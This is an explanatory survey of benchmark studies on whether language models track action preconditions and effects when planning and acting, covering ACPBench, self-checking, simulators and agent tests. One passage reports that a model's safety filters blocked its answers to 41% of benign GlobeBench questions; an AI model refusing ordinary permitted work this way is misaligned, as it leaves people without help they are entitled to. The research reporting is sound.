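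Many of the weaker models' answers were probably guesses. Several models favoured 1, 10 and 100, and most of the smaller models gave one of these three in the majority of their answers. The ferry sequence has only 12 steps, so 100 could not be right. Some of the 1s may come from the grading program, which takes the first number it finds and so could record 1 when a reply began with a numbered list of steps.

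### Why o1-preview was off by one

o1-mini scored 78% on the position question and o1-preview only 26%, although o1-preview did better in both other formats. When Kokel and colleagues looked at o1-preview's wrong answers, they found that 86% were off by exactly one position.

About 83 of o1-preview's 96 errors were off by one position. If the benchmark had accepted answers within one position of the correct step, o1-preview would have scored about 90%, the same as its yes/no score. Guessing would not produce this pattern. In a 12-step sequence, at most two of the 11 wrong positions are next to the correct one, so random wrong answers would be off by one at most 18% of the time.

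The answer key counts from zero, but this rule is unstated, so o1-preview may have gotten some answers wrong by counting from one. Counting from one can only make an answer too high, and some of its wrong answers were too low. Kokel and colleagues do not report how many errors went in each direction, so the numbering could explain most of them or only some.

Answers that are too low need another explanation. The steps appear in one long unnumbered string, so o1-preview may have identified the failing step and then miscounted. It may also have chosen the step before it, such as the crossing that took the ferry away from l0.

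Real reasoning errors could also produce answers that are one too high. In the ferry example, a model that overlooked the failure at step 5 might notice the one at step 6 and, counting from zero, answer 5. A model that found the right step but counted from one would also answer 5, so the answer alone cannot show which mistake the model made.

Miscounting, or misunderstanding where to start counting, still better explains most of the errors, because o1-preview was so often right about whether a sequence worked. The 26% is therefore not good evidence that it reasons worse than o1-mini about preconditions. Asking for the action itself instead of its number would settle the matter. PlanBench comes closer to this by also asking for an unmet precondition, which a model cannot get wrong just by miscounting.

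### Models that check their own plans

Some systems have a language model check a plan before anyone uses it, and others have the model review each action during execution. A checker's false-acceptance rate is the share of invalid plans it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of valid plans it rejects.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) and *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured both rates for GPT-4. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on plans from PlanBench. The false-acceptance rates for those two models are calculated from the published precision and recall.

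| Model and year of study | Plans | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Blocksworld, final plans only | 84% | 2% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | Blocksworld | 19% | 15% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | PlanBench | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | PlanBench | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 wrote a plan, checked it and revised it, for up to 15 rounds or until it accepted one. Of the 100 final plans, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 had accepted 38 of them. That does not mean it would accept 84% of invalid plans in general. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so the final plans are mostly ones that GPT-4 had accepted. If a checker accepts each invalid plan with probability a, the probability that it accepts at least one of k invalid plans is

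1 − (1 − a)ᵏ,

if the checks are independent. With the 19% rate from 2024 and 15 invalid plans in a row, this comes to about 95%. A checker that is right about most individual plans can therefore still let a bad one through if it gets enough chances.

The 2024 Blocksworld rates are less certain than the others because they correspond to 88 errors in 500 verdicts, or 82% accuracy, but the same results table lists an accuracy of 72%.

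On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every plan. It was 80% accurate, but 79% of the plans were invalid, so rejecting all of them would have scored about the same. Mystery Blocksworld differs from ordinary Blocksworld only in its names, so GPT-4 was evidently not just applying the stated rules. Stechly and colleagues also found that GPT-4's written criticisms often misjudged whether preconditions held.

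### Self-checking compared with a validator

The next table shows how many problems a model solved with one attempt, with repeated self-checking, and with the validator VAL checking instead. The GPT-4 results come from Valmeekam and colleagues. The others come from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), which used an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

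| Model | Problems | One attempt | Self-checking | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 50% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57% | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Mystery Blocksworld | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Logistics | 61% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Harder Logistics | 19% | 33% | 39% |

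Gemini's self-checking came close to VAL in several domains. On Mystery Blocksworld, it was as good as VAL at checking plans, and most problems remained unsolved because Gemini could not produce a valid plan. For the 3–5 block and Mystery problems, Gemini checked each plan five times and took a majority vote.

The checking prompt made much of the difference. It told Gemini to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state before moving on. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of this prompt and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems:

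| Checking prompt | First attempt | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Domain rules and the three-part routine | 56% | 80% |
| Routine only | 56% | 74% |
| Only told to verify each action | 55% | 64% |
| Only told to verify the plan with chain-of-thought reasoning | 56% | 58% |

With the last prompt, nearly all of the gain disappeared. Gemini also used only about 3,400 calls, compared with 6,100 for the full prompt, which suggests that it was accepting bad plans early. Gemini had to carry the state forward explicitly, and a general request to think step by step was not enough.

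Even with the full prompt, most of Gemini's remaining errors were false acceptances, and it rarely rejected a valid plan. It could also identify the right step but give a partly wrong reason. In one published trace, step 9 picks up block b2 while b3 is on top of it. Gemini correctly rejected that step because b2 was not clear, but it also wrote that b2 was not on the table, although step 4 had put it there.

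Self-checking raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 90% on the 3–5 block problems and GPT-4o from 43% to 64%, but it did not help the smaller Gemma 2 27B in Blocksworld. The improvement over GPT-4 in 2023 may also be partly due to the 16 worked examples in Gemini's planning prompt and the use of PDDL instead of English.

A checker is more useful if it can identify where a plan fails. In Blocksworld tests by Stechly and colleagues, with VAL as the checker, GPT-4 solved 60% of problems when told only that a plan was wrong and 87% when told the first error. This gap does not support their conclusion that the amount of feedback makes little difference. In the 2023 study, the figures were 74% and 86%, each based on only 50 problems. More attempts also helped without feedback, as GPT-4 solved 68% when the researchers repeated the original prompt up to 15 times and used VAL to pick out a valid plan.

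By 2025, the best models could judge almost perfectly whether a plan works. Ramani and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 99.6% of plans, even at its "low" reasoning setting, while GPT-4o was right on 80%. They asked only whether each plan was valid, so the result does not show how reliably GPT-5 can name the failing step or the missing precondition.

They also tried having the models translate each plan into a formal description for NuSMV, a program that checks such descriptions automatically. This lowered accuracy to 96% for GPT-5 (excluding the 7% of cases that produced no verdict) and to 52% for GPT-4o (excluding 35%). VAL has an advantage in these benchmarks because it starts from a correct PDDL domain. When a language model writes the formal description, errors in it can lead the checker to a wrong verdict.

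## Predicting what an action changes

A model that follows a plan has to update the state after every step. If it gets one effect wrong, it will check the next action's preconditions against the wrong facts. Progression questions test a single update. The model gets a state and an applicable action and has to predict what holds afterwards.

In the three-block example, unstack(A, B) divides the 16 facts into the four groups from which Kokel and colleagues drew their ACPBench questions:

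| Group | Facts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Still true | on-table(B), on-table(C), clear(C) | 3 |
| Newly true | holding(A), clear(B) | 2 |
| Newly false | on(A, B), clear(A), hand-empty | 3 |
| Still false | on-table(A), holding(B), holding(C) and the other five on(x, y) facts | 8 |

Unstacking a block changes only five facts, even in a world with 20 blocks and 441 facts. A model that always predicted no change would get 99% of those facts right, so choosing test facts at random would not make a useful test.

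The groups also require different checks. The model can find a newly true fact among the action's add effects, but a still-true fact may not appear in the action at all, so the model has to find it in the old state and check that the action doesn't delete it.

### The effects of one action

ACPBench Hard requires two lists, the facts an action makes true and the facts it makes false, and gives credit only if both are exact. In one question, a ferry at dock l1 unloads car c2. The correct answer lists two facts that become true (the ferry is empty and c2 is at l1) and one that becomes false (c2 is on board). The table compares this format with the two easier ones from ACPBench. Each score is based on 130 questions.

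| Model (2024) | Yes/no | One of four | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 48% | 40% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 72% | 55% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 79% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| o1-mini | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 96% | 89% |

The best of the four small and medium-sized models, Granite 34B Code (2024), got 43% of the open questions right. Several other large models came close to GPT-4o: GPT OSS 120B (August 2025) scored 79%, DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) 77%, DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) 76% and GPT OSS 20B (August 2025) 72%. o1-preview was the only reasoning model clearly ahead of the ordinary models.

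All these models did far better here than at listing applicable actions, where Granite 34B Code scored 2%, GPT-4o 25% and o1-preview 44%. This is probably because the answer is short and concerns a single action. Suppose an empty ferry is at a dock where nine cars are waiting. Ten actions are applicable, nine boardings and one crossing, and each extra car adds another. Boarding a car changes three facts, however many other cars there are. To find those facts, a model has to consider only the effects of boarding, but to list the applicable actions it has to check every action.

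Exact scoring is also less harsh when answers are short. If a model makes each judgment correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, its whole answer will be correct 86% of the time with three effects and 77% with five, but only 13% of the time when it must judge 40 candidate actions.

o1-preview sometimes missed real effects of an action and sometimes invented effects. Kokel and colleagues report that it failed to mention that a block becomes clear when the hand stacks it on another. The domain's unusual definition of "clear" may explain this omission, because the block was already clear in the everyday sense. o1-preview also missed that taking a picture leaves a rover's camera uncalibrated.

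Errors in which a model invents an effect are harder to excuse. In one case, o1-preview answered that sending rock data to the lander would empty the rover's store and undo the rock analysis. Sending the data only transmits a copy, so it leaves both the rock and the analysis intact.

Incomplete descriptions cause some of the errors. When Kokel and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 the PDDL files, which state every effect, its score rose from 76% to 87%, eliminating nearly half of its errors. The gain probably came from the added information rather than the notation. In ActionReasoningBench, where the English descriptions already spell out the effects, Handa and colleagues found that switching to PDDL lowered GPT-4o's score on open questions by 16 points. That comparison, however, covers only a tenth of the test set and combines all question types.

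### Direct effects, unchanging facts and false facts

ActionReasoningBench tests what holds after 1, 10 or 19 actions, and Handa and colleagues broke down the true/false results by kind of fact:

- **Base facts** change only as the direct result of an action, such as whether a gripper is carrying a ball.
- **Derived facts** depend on other facts. Whether a block is clear, for example, depends on whether another block is on top of it.
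- **Self-derived facts** obey a rule about themselves, such as that a truck can be in only one place at a time.
- **Static facts** never change, such as which locations are connected.

The table shows the scores of two models from 2024 after 1, 10 and 19 actions.

| Kind of fact | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 81%, 89%, 90% | 75%, 76%, 76% |
| Derived | 83%, 75%, 74% | 80%, 73%, 67% |
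| Self-derived | 86%, 78%, 80% | 81%, 69%, 72% |
| Static | 85%, 79%, 83% | 80%, 70%, 68% |

Handa and colleagues conclude that models track direct effects reliably but do worse on derived and static facts as action sequences get longer. They suggest that models overlook static facts in a long sequence because those facts don't appear in any of the actions.

The evidence that longer sequences lower scores is stronger for derived facts than for static ones. Most of these scores have a standard error of four to seven points, so GPT-4o's small drop on static facts could be chance. On derived facts, all four models in the study got worse, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76% to 44%. After fine-tuning on similar questions, the same model's score on static facts rose from 89% to 97% as sequences grew. So longer sequences don't necessarily make static facts harder, at least for a model that has learned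 which facts never change.

The open questions show a similar contrast. When GPT-4o had to give the effects of one further action, it scored 83%, 76% and 77% after the three sequence lengths. When it had to list all the properties of one object, which may depend on any earlier step, its score fell from 88% to 82% and then 67%. On questions that asked for a number, such as how many actions are possible, one missed or invented item makes the answer wrong, and GPT-4o got only about 10% right at every length.

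Models were about 12 points less accurate on questions about facts that do not hold, such as whether a certain block is not on the table, than on questions about true facts. (In their introduction, Handa and colleagues attribute this figure to questions that mix true and false facts, but their results tables fit the description here.) After ten actions, GPT-4o scored 82% on true facts and 66% on false ones. When a question asked for both, the models usually listed the true facts correctly but had trouble with the false ones.

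One reason may be that a description mostly lists what is true and leaves the reader to treat everything else as false. To conclude that block b3 is not on the table, a model has to notice that the description doesn't say it is. A model that overlooks what is false will also tend to miss unmet preconditions and try actions it cannot carry out.

### Effects that follow from general rules

In all the questions so far, the action's description lists its effects. Real actions also have indirect effects, or ramifications. For example, driving a car also moves the bag on its back seat, although a description of driving wouldn't normally list that effect.

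Handa and colleagues added rules of this kind to their domains. In their version of Blocksworld, a block is stable if it is clear and on the table. It can be painted if it is stable and the hand is empty. It is on display if it can be painted and nothing is on top of it. These rules give the following results in the three-block example.

| Property | At the start | After unstack(A, B) | After put-down(A) |
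|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | C | B, C | A, B, C |
| Can be painted | C | None | A, B, C |
| On display | C | None | A, B, C |

Taking A off B makes B clear and therefore stable. It also fills the hand, so C can no longer be painted and is no longer on display, although nothing has touched C. A program can still compute the answer by working out the basic facts first and then applying the extra rules in order. The chain can be up to four steps long. What is on top of a block determines whether it is clear, then whether it is stable, then whether it can be painted, and then whether it is on display.

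On open questions with these rules, GPT-4o answered 0% correctly and o1-preview 18.4%. The samples are very small. The percentages and standard errors for o1-preview imply 7 correct answers out of 38, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 33%.

The open format also accounts for part of the failure. Many of these questions ask for every property of the state, sometimes including the false ones, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. On true/false questions with the same rules, GPT-4o scored 81% after one action and 57% after both 10 and 19 actions, with 21 questions at each length. The last two scores are close to guessing, but GPT-4o could clearly answer some questions about the altered domains.

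Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o recalled the standard domains instead of reading the altered ones. The standard domains are public, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data, and its answers often left out the added properties. Those omissions fit the suspicion, but a model that loses track of a long list would also make them.

The one GPT-4o answer published in full points to a different problem. GPT-4o stated the new rules and used them to conclude that blocks b3, b4 and b6 were stable, could be painted and were on display. It was right about b3, but it called b4 and b6 clear even though it had written a few lines earlier that each had another block on top. All six wrong conclusions about b4 and b6 followed correctly from those two mistakes.

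The published o1-preview answer went wrong even earlier. Taking block b9 off b8 leaves b9 in the hand, but the answer had b9 on the table and the hand empty, so it listed three blocks as paintable when none were. The question used the word "removed" where the rules used "unstacking", which may have contributed to the error.

Two answers are too few to show how often this happens, but in both the model applied the added rules to basic facts it had already got wrong, and each wrong fact led to several more. A good way to test the recall explanation would be to add similar rules to a newly invented domain, which no model could have seen in training.

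### Predicting the next state of a simulation

Researchers have also tested progression outside PDDL by asking language models to act as a simulator. The model receives an action and either the current state or the history so far, then predicts what happens next in the simulated world.

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. They separated the changes an action causes directly from the changes the environment makes next. If a player turns on a tap, the direct change is that the tap is on, and the environment's change is that the cup in the sink fills.

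GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77% of the changes that an action caused directly. For changes made by the environment, its best score was 50% with the games' written rules and 24% without them. When the environment changed nothing, its best score was 94%. When GPT-4 had to predict both the action's direct effects and the environment's, it got at most 60% of whole steps right.

GPT-4 handled simple on/off properties well but struggled with properties that required arithmetic, common sense or science, such as temperature or the focus of a camera. When it had to predict both an action's direct effects and changes by the environment, it often left out environmental changes that it could predict on their own, seemingly because predicting the direct effects interfered.

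Four members of Wang's team also tried some of the same questions. They scored 80%, and GPT-4 scored about 50%. The team had chosen games where GPT-4 did especially badly and picked questions so that it would get about half right. The comparison therefore shows that people can do the task, but it doesn't measure the average gap between people and GPT-4.

Later researchers trained models specifically to predict what an action changes. *RLVR-World* (2025) uses the same games and a simple reward for correct predictions. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning on examples by 35 points for steps where nothing changed, but by only 9 points for steps where something did. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that predicts what an AI agent will see next in seven settings, including web pages, Android phones and software development.

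*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, evaluates 20 models on 1,632 questions about code, business software, games, science and customer service. The researchers ran each final action on a real system or a purpose-built simulator to obtain the correct response. GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored highest with 50%, followed by Grok 4.6 (August 2026) with 28%. Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) scored 26%, but safety filters blocked its answers to 41% of the questions, and each blocked answer counted as a failure. The specialised Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 14%. There were 631 questions that no model solved.

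These scores are low partly because many questions are very long. Some histories run to more than a thousand turns, and a predicted response fails if any value in it is wrong.

At first sight, the results also suggest that indirect effects defeat current models. Saban and colleagues sorted the questions by how far an action's changes reach. Average success was 43% when the action changed nothing but 5% when it changed things that it did not name. In their abstract, they connect this drop with changes that must spread to dependent objects. For most of the hardest group, however, they assigned the label when they designed the question, without comparing the state before and after the action. The questions for which they did make that comparison show no such drop:

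| What the action changes | All questions | Questions with a measured label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% (552 questions) | 43% (552 questions) |
| One thing that it names | 27% (33) | 49% (18) |
| Several things that it names | 28% (59) | 37% (44) |
| Something that it does not name | 5% (977) | 52% (24) |

Almost all of the 953 other questions in the last row are audits, in which the final action is a request for a detailed report on a state built up over a long history. They may be difficult because of the long history, the hidden state, the length of the answer or all three. On the 32 questions written specifically to test side effects, the models averaged 38%, about twice their overall average of 20%. Saban and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show that wider effects cause the errors.

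In one of the audits, models must decide which requests to allow under rules that depend on a number called a resource's capability. This number changes 49 times over 720 turns and is never displayed. GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated it as 89 for the first request and allowed the request. Grok 4.6 calculated 262 and refused, although every later step followed correctly from that wrong number. GPT-4o had made the same kind of mistake with its blocks two years earlier. Across the 22 questions that Saban and colleagues read closely, the models differed mainly in how well they tracked hidden state, and much less in how they applied the rules.

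GlobeBench also includes actions that fail, for example because the agent lacks permission or has used up a quota. The models correctly predicted 53% of these outcomes, compared with 16% when the action succeeded. This is largely because questions about failures tend to be short, and most of the gap disappears among questions built in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91 of the 94 questions about failures that it answered, although the filters had removed many others.

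The models still missed some failures whose causes came further back in the game. In one game, the player tried to craft an item after using up the crafting quota. Qwen 3.8 Max (August 2026) predicted success, which would have been reasonable based on that action alone, but the game had set the quota eleven turns earlier.

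## Precondition violations in the plans models write and carry out

To write a plan, a model must choose each action and keep track of the state until it reaches the goal, which combines skills that the benchmarks test separately. An agent that acts as it goes can also observe the world between actions, which should make the task easier.

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) compared planning and acting on the same tasks. In the offline setting, a model read the task and wrote a complete plan. In the online setting, it worked as an agent, carrying out one action at a time through software tools. The study covers 1,800 attempts, or episodes, with 1,200 offline and 600 online.

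### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

The researchers used five domains with ten tasks each, eight solvable and two unsolvable. Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper are standard domains. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The researchers wrote the other two domains, Hospital and LoadBalancing, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The shortest valid plans range from 2 to 63 actions.

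The models saw only English descriptions, and VAL checked every action against the hidden PDDL rules. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions from the PDDL files, and the researchers checked them by hand. The descriptions state what each action requires, so these tasks depend very little on unstated preconditions.

In the first LoadBalancing task, servers s1 and s2 each handle one batch of web traffic, and a third batch is waiting. The goal is to have all three batches on s1 and to power off s2. A valid plan has four steps: take the batch off s2, assign it to s1, assign the waiting batch to s1, and power off s2. An agent that starts by powering off s2 violates a precondition, because a server must have no load when it is powered off.

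Online agents had nine tools: seven for inspecting the task or the state, one for acting, and one for ending the episode. An agent that named a nonexistent object got an error message and could continue, but attempting an inapplicable action ended the episode. The researchers chose to end it because such an action could be unsafe or physically impossible in a real system.

The study tested four non-reasoning models: GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o (both 2024), and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash (both 2025). Each model tried every task once with each of six prompting methods and three agent designs.

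### Executable plans and successful plans

Between 46% and 64% of offline plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action, depending on the prompting method. These plans made up 89% of offline failures. Another 2.5% to 9% of plans were executable but did not reach the goal.

The table shows how many of the 40 solvable tasks each model solved, with the share of executable attempts in brackets. In ReAct, the simplest of the three agent designs, the agent writes a short thought, makes one tool call, reads the result and repeats.

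| Model | Offline, direct request | Offline, chain-of-thought | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 12.5% (12.5%) | 27.5% (32.5%) | 7.5% (20%) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 57.5% (62.5%) | 77.5% (80%) | 40% (52.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (2025) | 25% (45%) | 22.5% (27.5%) | 12.5% (17.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 45% (47.5%) | 62.5% (65%) | 32.5% (42.5%) |

GPT-4o had the best result both offline and online. With chain-of-thought prompting, 32 of its 40 plans were executable, meaning they respected the preconditions, and 31 of those reached the goal. With direct prompting, Flash-Lite wrote 18 executable plans, but eight of them missed the goal.

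Executability is a poor measure on its own because an agent can score well by doing very little. An episode with no actions counts as executable. In one of the online designs, GPT-4o mini avoided precondition violations in 30% of episodes but completed no tasks.

Logistics has the longest plans, with shortest solutions of 9 to 63 actions, yet 41% of offline attempts there were executable, compared with 33% in Blocksworld, where the shortest solutions take 4 to 14. If errors were independent, they would add up in long plans as they do in long lists of applicable actions. A model that got each action right 95% of the time would then write an executable plan 60% of the time with 10 actions and 4% of the time with 63. But Logistics plans consist largely of loading, driving, flying and unloading, and a model that gets this routine right once can repeat it. Blocksworld plans require more care,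 despite being shorter, because moving one block often blocks another.

Hospital was the hardest domain offline, with 28% of attempts successful, although its shortest solutions have at most 11 actions. Moving or discharging a patient leaves the old bed dirty, and nobody else can use it until someone cleans it. A model that fails to track this effect will try to put the next patient in a dirty bed.

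The study provides less evidence about which prompt is best. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's success rate by 20 points. But with only 40 solvable tasks, a difference had to be at least 25 points to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and none was that large. Tree of Thoughts, which has the model propose and score several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rates of three of the four models.

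### Why acting need not be harder than planning

Every model did worse online than offline, and the best result fell from 77.5% to 40%. All four models scored lower with ReAct than with a direct offline request. Depending on the agent design, 66% to 68% of online episodes on solvable tasks ended in a precondition violation.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that the online setting itself does not force this drop. Their proof describes an agent that copies an offline planner:

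1. The agent asks for the task overview, the list of objects, the list of actions and the current state. These four calls change nothing, and together they determine the task.
2. It runs the offline planner internally and gets a plan.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time.
4. It reports that it has finished.

Both settings use the same rules and starting state, and no action has a random outcome, so every action that was applicable in the offline check is also applicable online, and the agent ends in the same final state. If the planner concludes that the task is unsolvable, the agent reports that.

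A plan of n actions needs n + 5 calls. The limit was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger. The four-step server plan needs nine calls, and every successful offline plan in the study would have fitted within its limit.

Ending an episode after one inapplicable action doesn't explain the drop either, because one such action also invalidates an offline plan. The cause must lie in the agent, meaning the model plus the prompts and software around it.

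The proof does not show which part of the agent is at fault. The researchers suspect that the agents are overconfident, committing to one action at a time before they have a complete plan and rarely checking their beliefs about the state. This is plausible, but they did not test an agent that had to write a full plan before its first action. Such a test would separate the effect of early commitment from the other differences between the two settings.

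Agents can also fail because they choose one step at a time. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents search for answers in a network of linked facts, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B (2024). Agents that picked the best-looking next step often went wrong early and rarely recovered, while agents that simulated a few steps ahead did better. Looking ahead made little difference once the researchers forced every agent to take a correct first step. But an action can be short-sighted even when its preconditions are met, so this explanation fits agents that wander away from the goal better than it fits the main failure in the online tests, which was attempting impossible actions.

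### Checking the state before acting

*Before Agents Decide* (2026) uses the term "epistemic actions" for actions that only gather information about the world without changing it. It argues that an agent should judge whether it has enough evidence before it does anything else.

The instructions advised the agents tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues to check the state when unsure, but only 7.3% of their actions followed a fresh check. An average episode had 5.8 actions and 0.5 checks. In 58% of the episodes with at least one action, the agent never checked the state.

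The 7.3% figure may overstate how careless the agents were. Nothing in these domains changes unless the agent changes it, so an agent that tracks the state correctly needs to check only once. GPT-4o solved the server task this way, with one check followed by four actions, and the study's measure therefore counted it as checking before only 25% of its actions.

Episodes with no state check are more worrying because they may weaken the researchers' argument that rare checking cannot explain why agents do worse than offline planners, which never check anything. An offline planner receives the full starting situation in its prompt, while an online agent gets only a summary in the task overview and has to ask for the rest. The state check is one of the four calls on which the proof relies. An agent that skipped it may have known less than the offline planner, unless it looked up the missing facts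 object by object. In the server task, the summary happens to include everything the plan needs. If summaries for other tasks leave facts out, rare checking could account for part of the drop in performance.

Checking matters more when the agent can't see everything at the start. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on finding a coin in a building with unknown connections between rooms, and also tested the DeepSeek and Qwen models on household tasks. Cautious agents planned only with facts they had been given or had observed, while bold agents guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal.

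The cautious and bold agents solved similar shares of the tasks, but the cautious ones attempted far fewer impossible actions. The exception was in the household tasks when the models wrote PDDL for a conventional planner, where the cautious version had more rejected attempts than the bold one. Bold agents made about 40% fewer calls to the model when the prompt included reliable statistics about which rooms were connected, but saved much less without them.

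### A critic that sees only what the agent sees

One way to prevent violations is to have a second model call review each action before the agent carries it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added such a critic to ReAct. The critic was the same language model reading the same history, and it could not itself check the state.

The critic barely reduced violations, which ended 66% of episodes on solvable tasks with it and 67% without it. It also rejected many proposals, and each rejected proposal used up a call. As a result, 15% of episodes ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for plain ReAct, and token use rose by 80%. If the agent wrongly treats a server as idle, a critic with the same information is likely to make the same mistake. Similarly, when GPT-4 checked its own finished plans in 2023, it accepted most of the invalid ones.

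The study's other two self-correction methods could hardly have prevented precondition violations. In Reflexion, the agent keeps a memory of lessons from its mistakes, but here a precondition violation ended the episode, so the agent wrote lessons only after badly formed calls. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own plan, but the researchers limited the criticism to wrong names, wrong arguments and formatting. The results therefore do not show that reflection or self-criticism in general fails to prevent violations.

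One recommendation is to put a validator between the agent and its environment that would block every action whose preconditions are not met. The agent could then try a different action. The recommendation leaves open whether agents would make good use of the second attempt.

In other results from 2026, the bold agents in the coin and household tasks could continue after a rejected action, and they solved about as many tasks as the cautious ones. But *OdysseyArena* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit error messages in 13 of 47 failed runs that its researchers read closely.

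### The same model with reasoning on and off

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left out reasoning models because the inventors of these prompting methods designed them for ordinary models. They warn that reasoning models may behave differently. They ran each configuration only once per task, so their margins of error cover differences between tasks but not between repeated runs. The 95% interval for the best online result runs from 25% to 55%.

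*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) provides the closest test of what reasoning adds. It used two small models, Qwen3-8B (2025) and Qwen3.5-9B (2026), whose reasoning can be switched on and off. An agent had to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background process locked or unlocked a file and reported which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could work this out from the history or check with a command.

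| Model | Moves or deletions aimed at locked files, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 3.4–4.8% |

The ranges cover three versions of the test, which differed in how much of the agent's earlier writing stayed in the prompt. Violations stayed low even when the researchers deleted all earlier reasoning before each turn. Most of the benefit therefore came from the agent working out the state again when it acted.

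Old notes could even increase errors. In 75 test cases, the agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked before the background process locked it. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it could not. With reasoning on and the notes visible, it made the same error in 21 cases. All 21 involved files whose locks had switched earlier, and labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence roughly halved such errors.

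Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the agents an accurate table of every file's lock and location, but this did not help as much as reasoning did. Checking the state more often might therefore prevent fewer violations than the online results suggest, at least for models that act without reasoning. However, both models are small, and the task has only four files.

Larger reasoning models can write long plans without violating any preconditions. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 competition-style tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Some of the valid plans were longer than 200 steps. They did not report how many of the failed plans contained an inapplicable action.

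*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Models planned sequences of software tool calls, and a program checked each plan and allowed one repair. Planning turns still ended with an invalid plan 23% of the time for gpt-oss-20b (2025), 19% for Qwen3-32B (2025) and 4% for GPT-5 mini (2025). In tasks where one tool depended on another's effects, many plans that passed the check still took unnecessary steps or changed things in the wrong order.

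State-tracking errors are a small share of the mistakes strong models make when planning under many constraints. In *PlanningBench* (2026), they account for 11% of GPT-5.4's errors at its highest reasoning setting and 9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Wrong calculations and assignments account for more than 60% of each model's errors. The tasks are mostly about scheduling and allocation, so these percentages may not apply to an agent that changes the world step by step.

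### Recognising that no plan exists

An agent can also fail by pursuing a goal it can never reach. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested this by making small changes to solvable tasks. In Gripper, for example, the robot needs a free gripper to pick up a ball, and a gripper becomes free only when the robot drops a ball from it. In one altered task, neither gripper is free at the start and neither is holding a ball. The robot has no ball to drop, so it can never free a gripper or pick up a ball.

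The prompts explained how to declare a task unsolvable, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 episodes on unsolvable tasks (8.9%). More than half of the 22 correct offline answers came from one Gripper task. Offline, the models never recognised an unsolvable Blocksworld task, although some were unsolvable because the goal was a tower in which the blocks rest on each other in a circle. Online, about nine in ten of the episodes in which the models failed to declare a task unsolvable ended in a precondition violation.

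The opposite mistake, claiming that a solvable task had no plan, happened only once in 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks. When the model claimed that a task was impossible, it was right 32 times out of 33. The absence of such a claim was very little evidence that a task was solvable, because unsolvable tasks made up 20% of all episodes and 18.6% of the episodes without a claim.

The offline prompt included an instruction for models to prefer actions they could justify when unsure, which may have encouraged them to keep trying. Detection was just as rare online, at 8.3%, though the online instructions had no such line.

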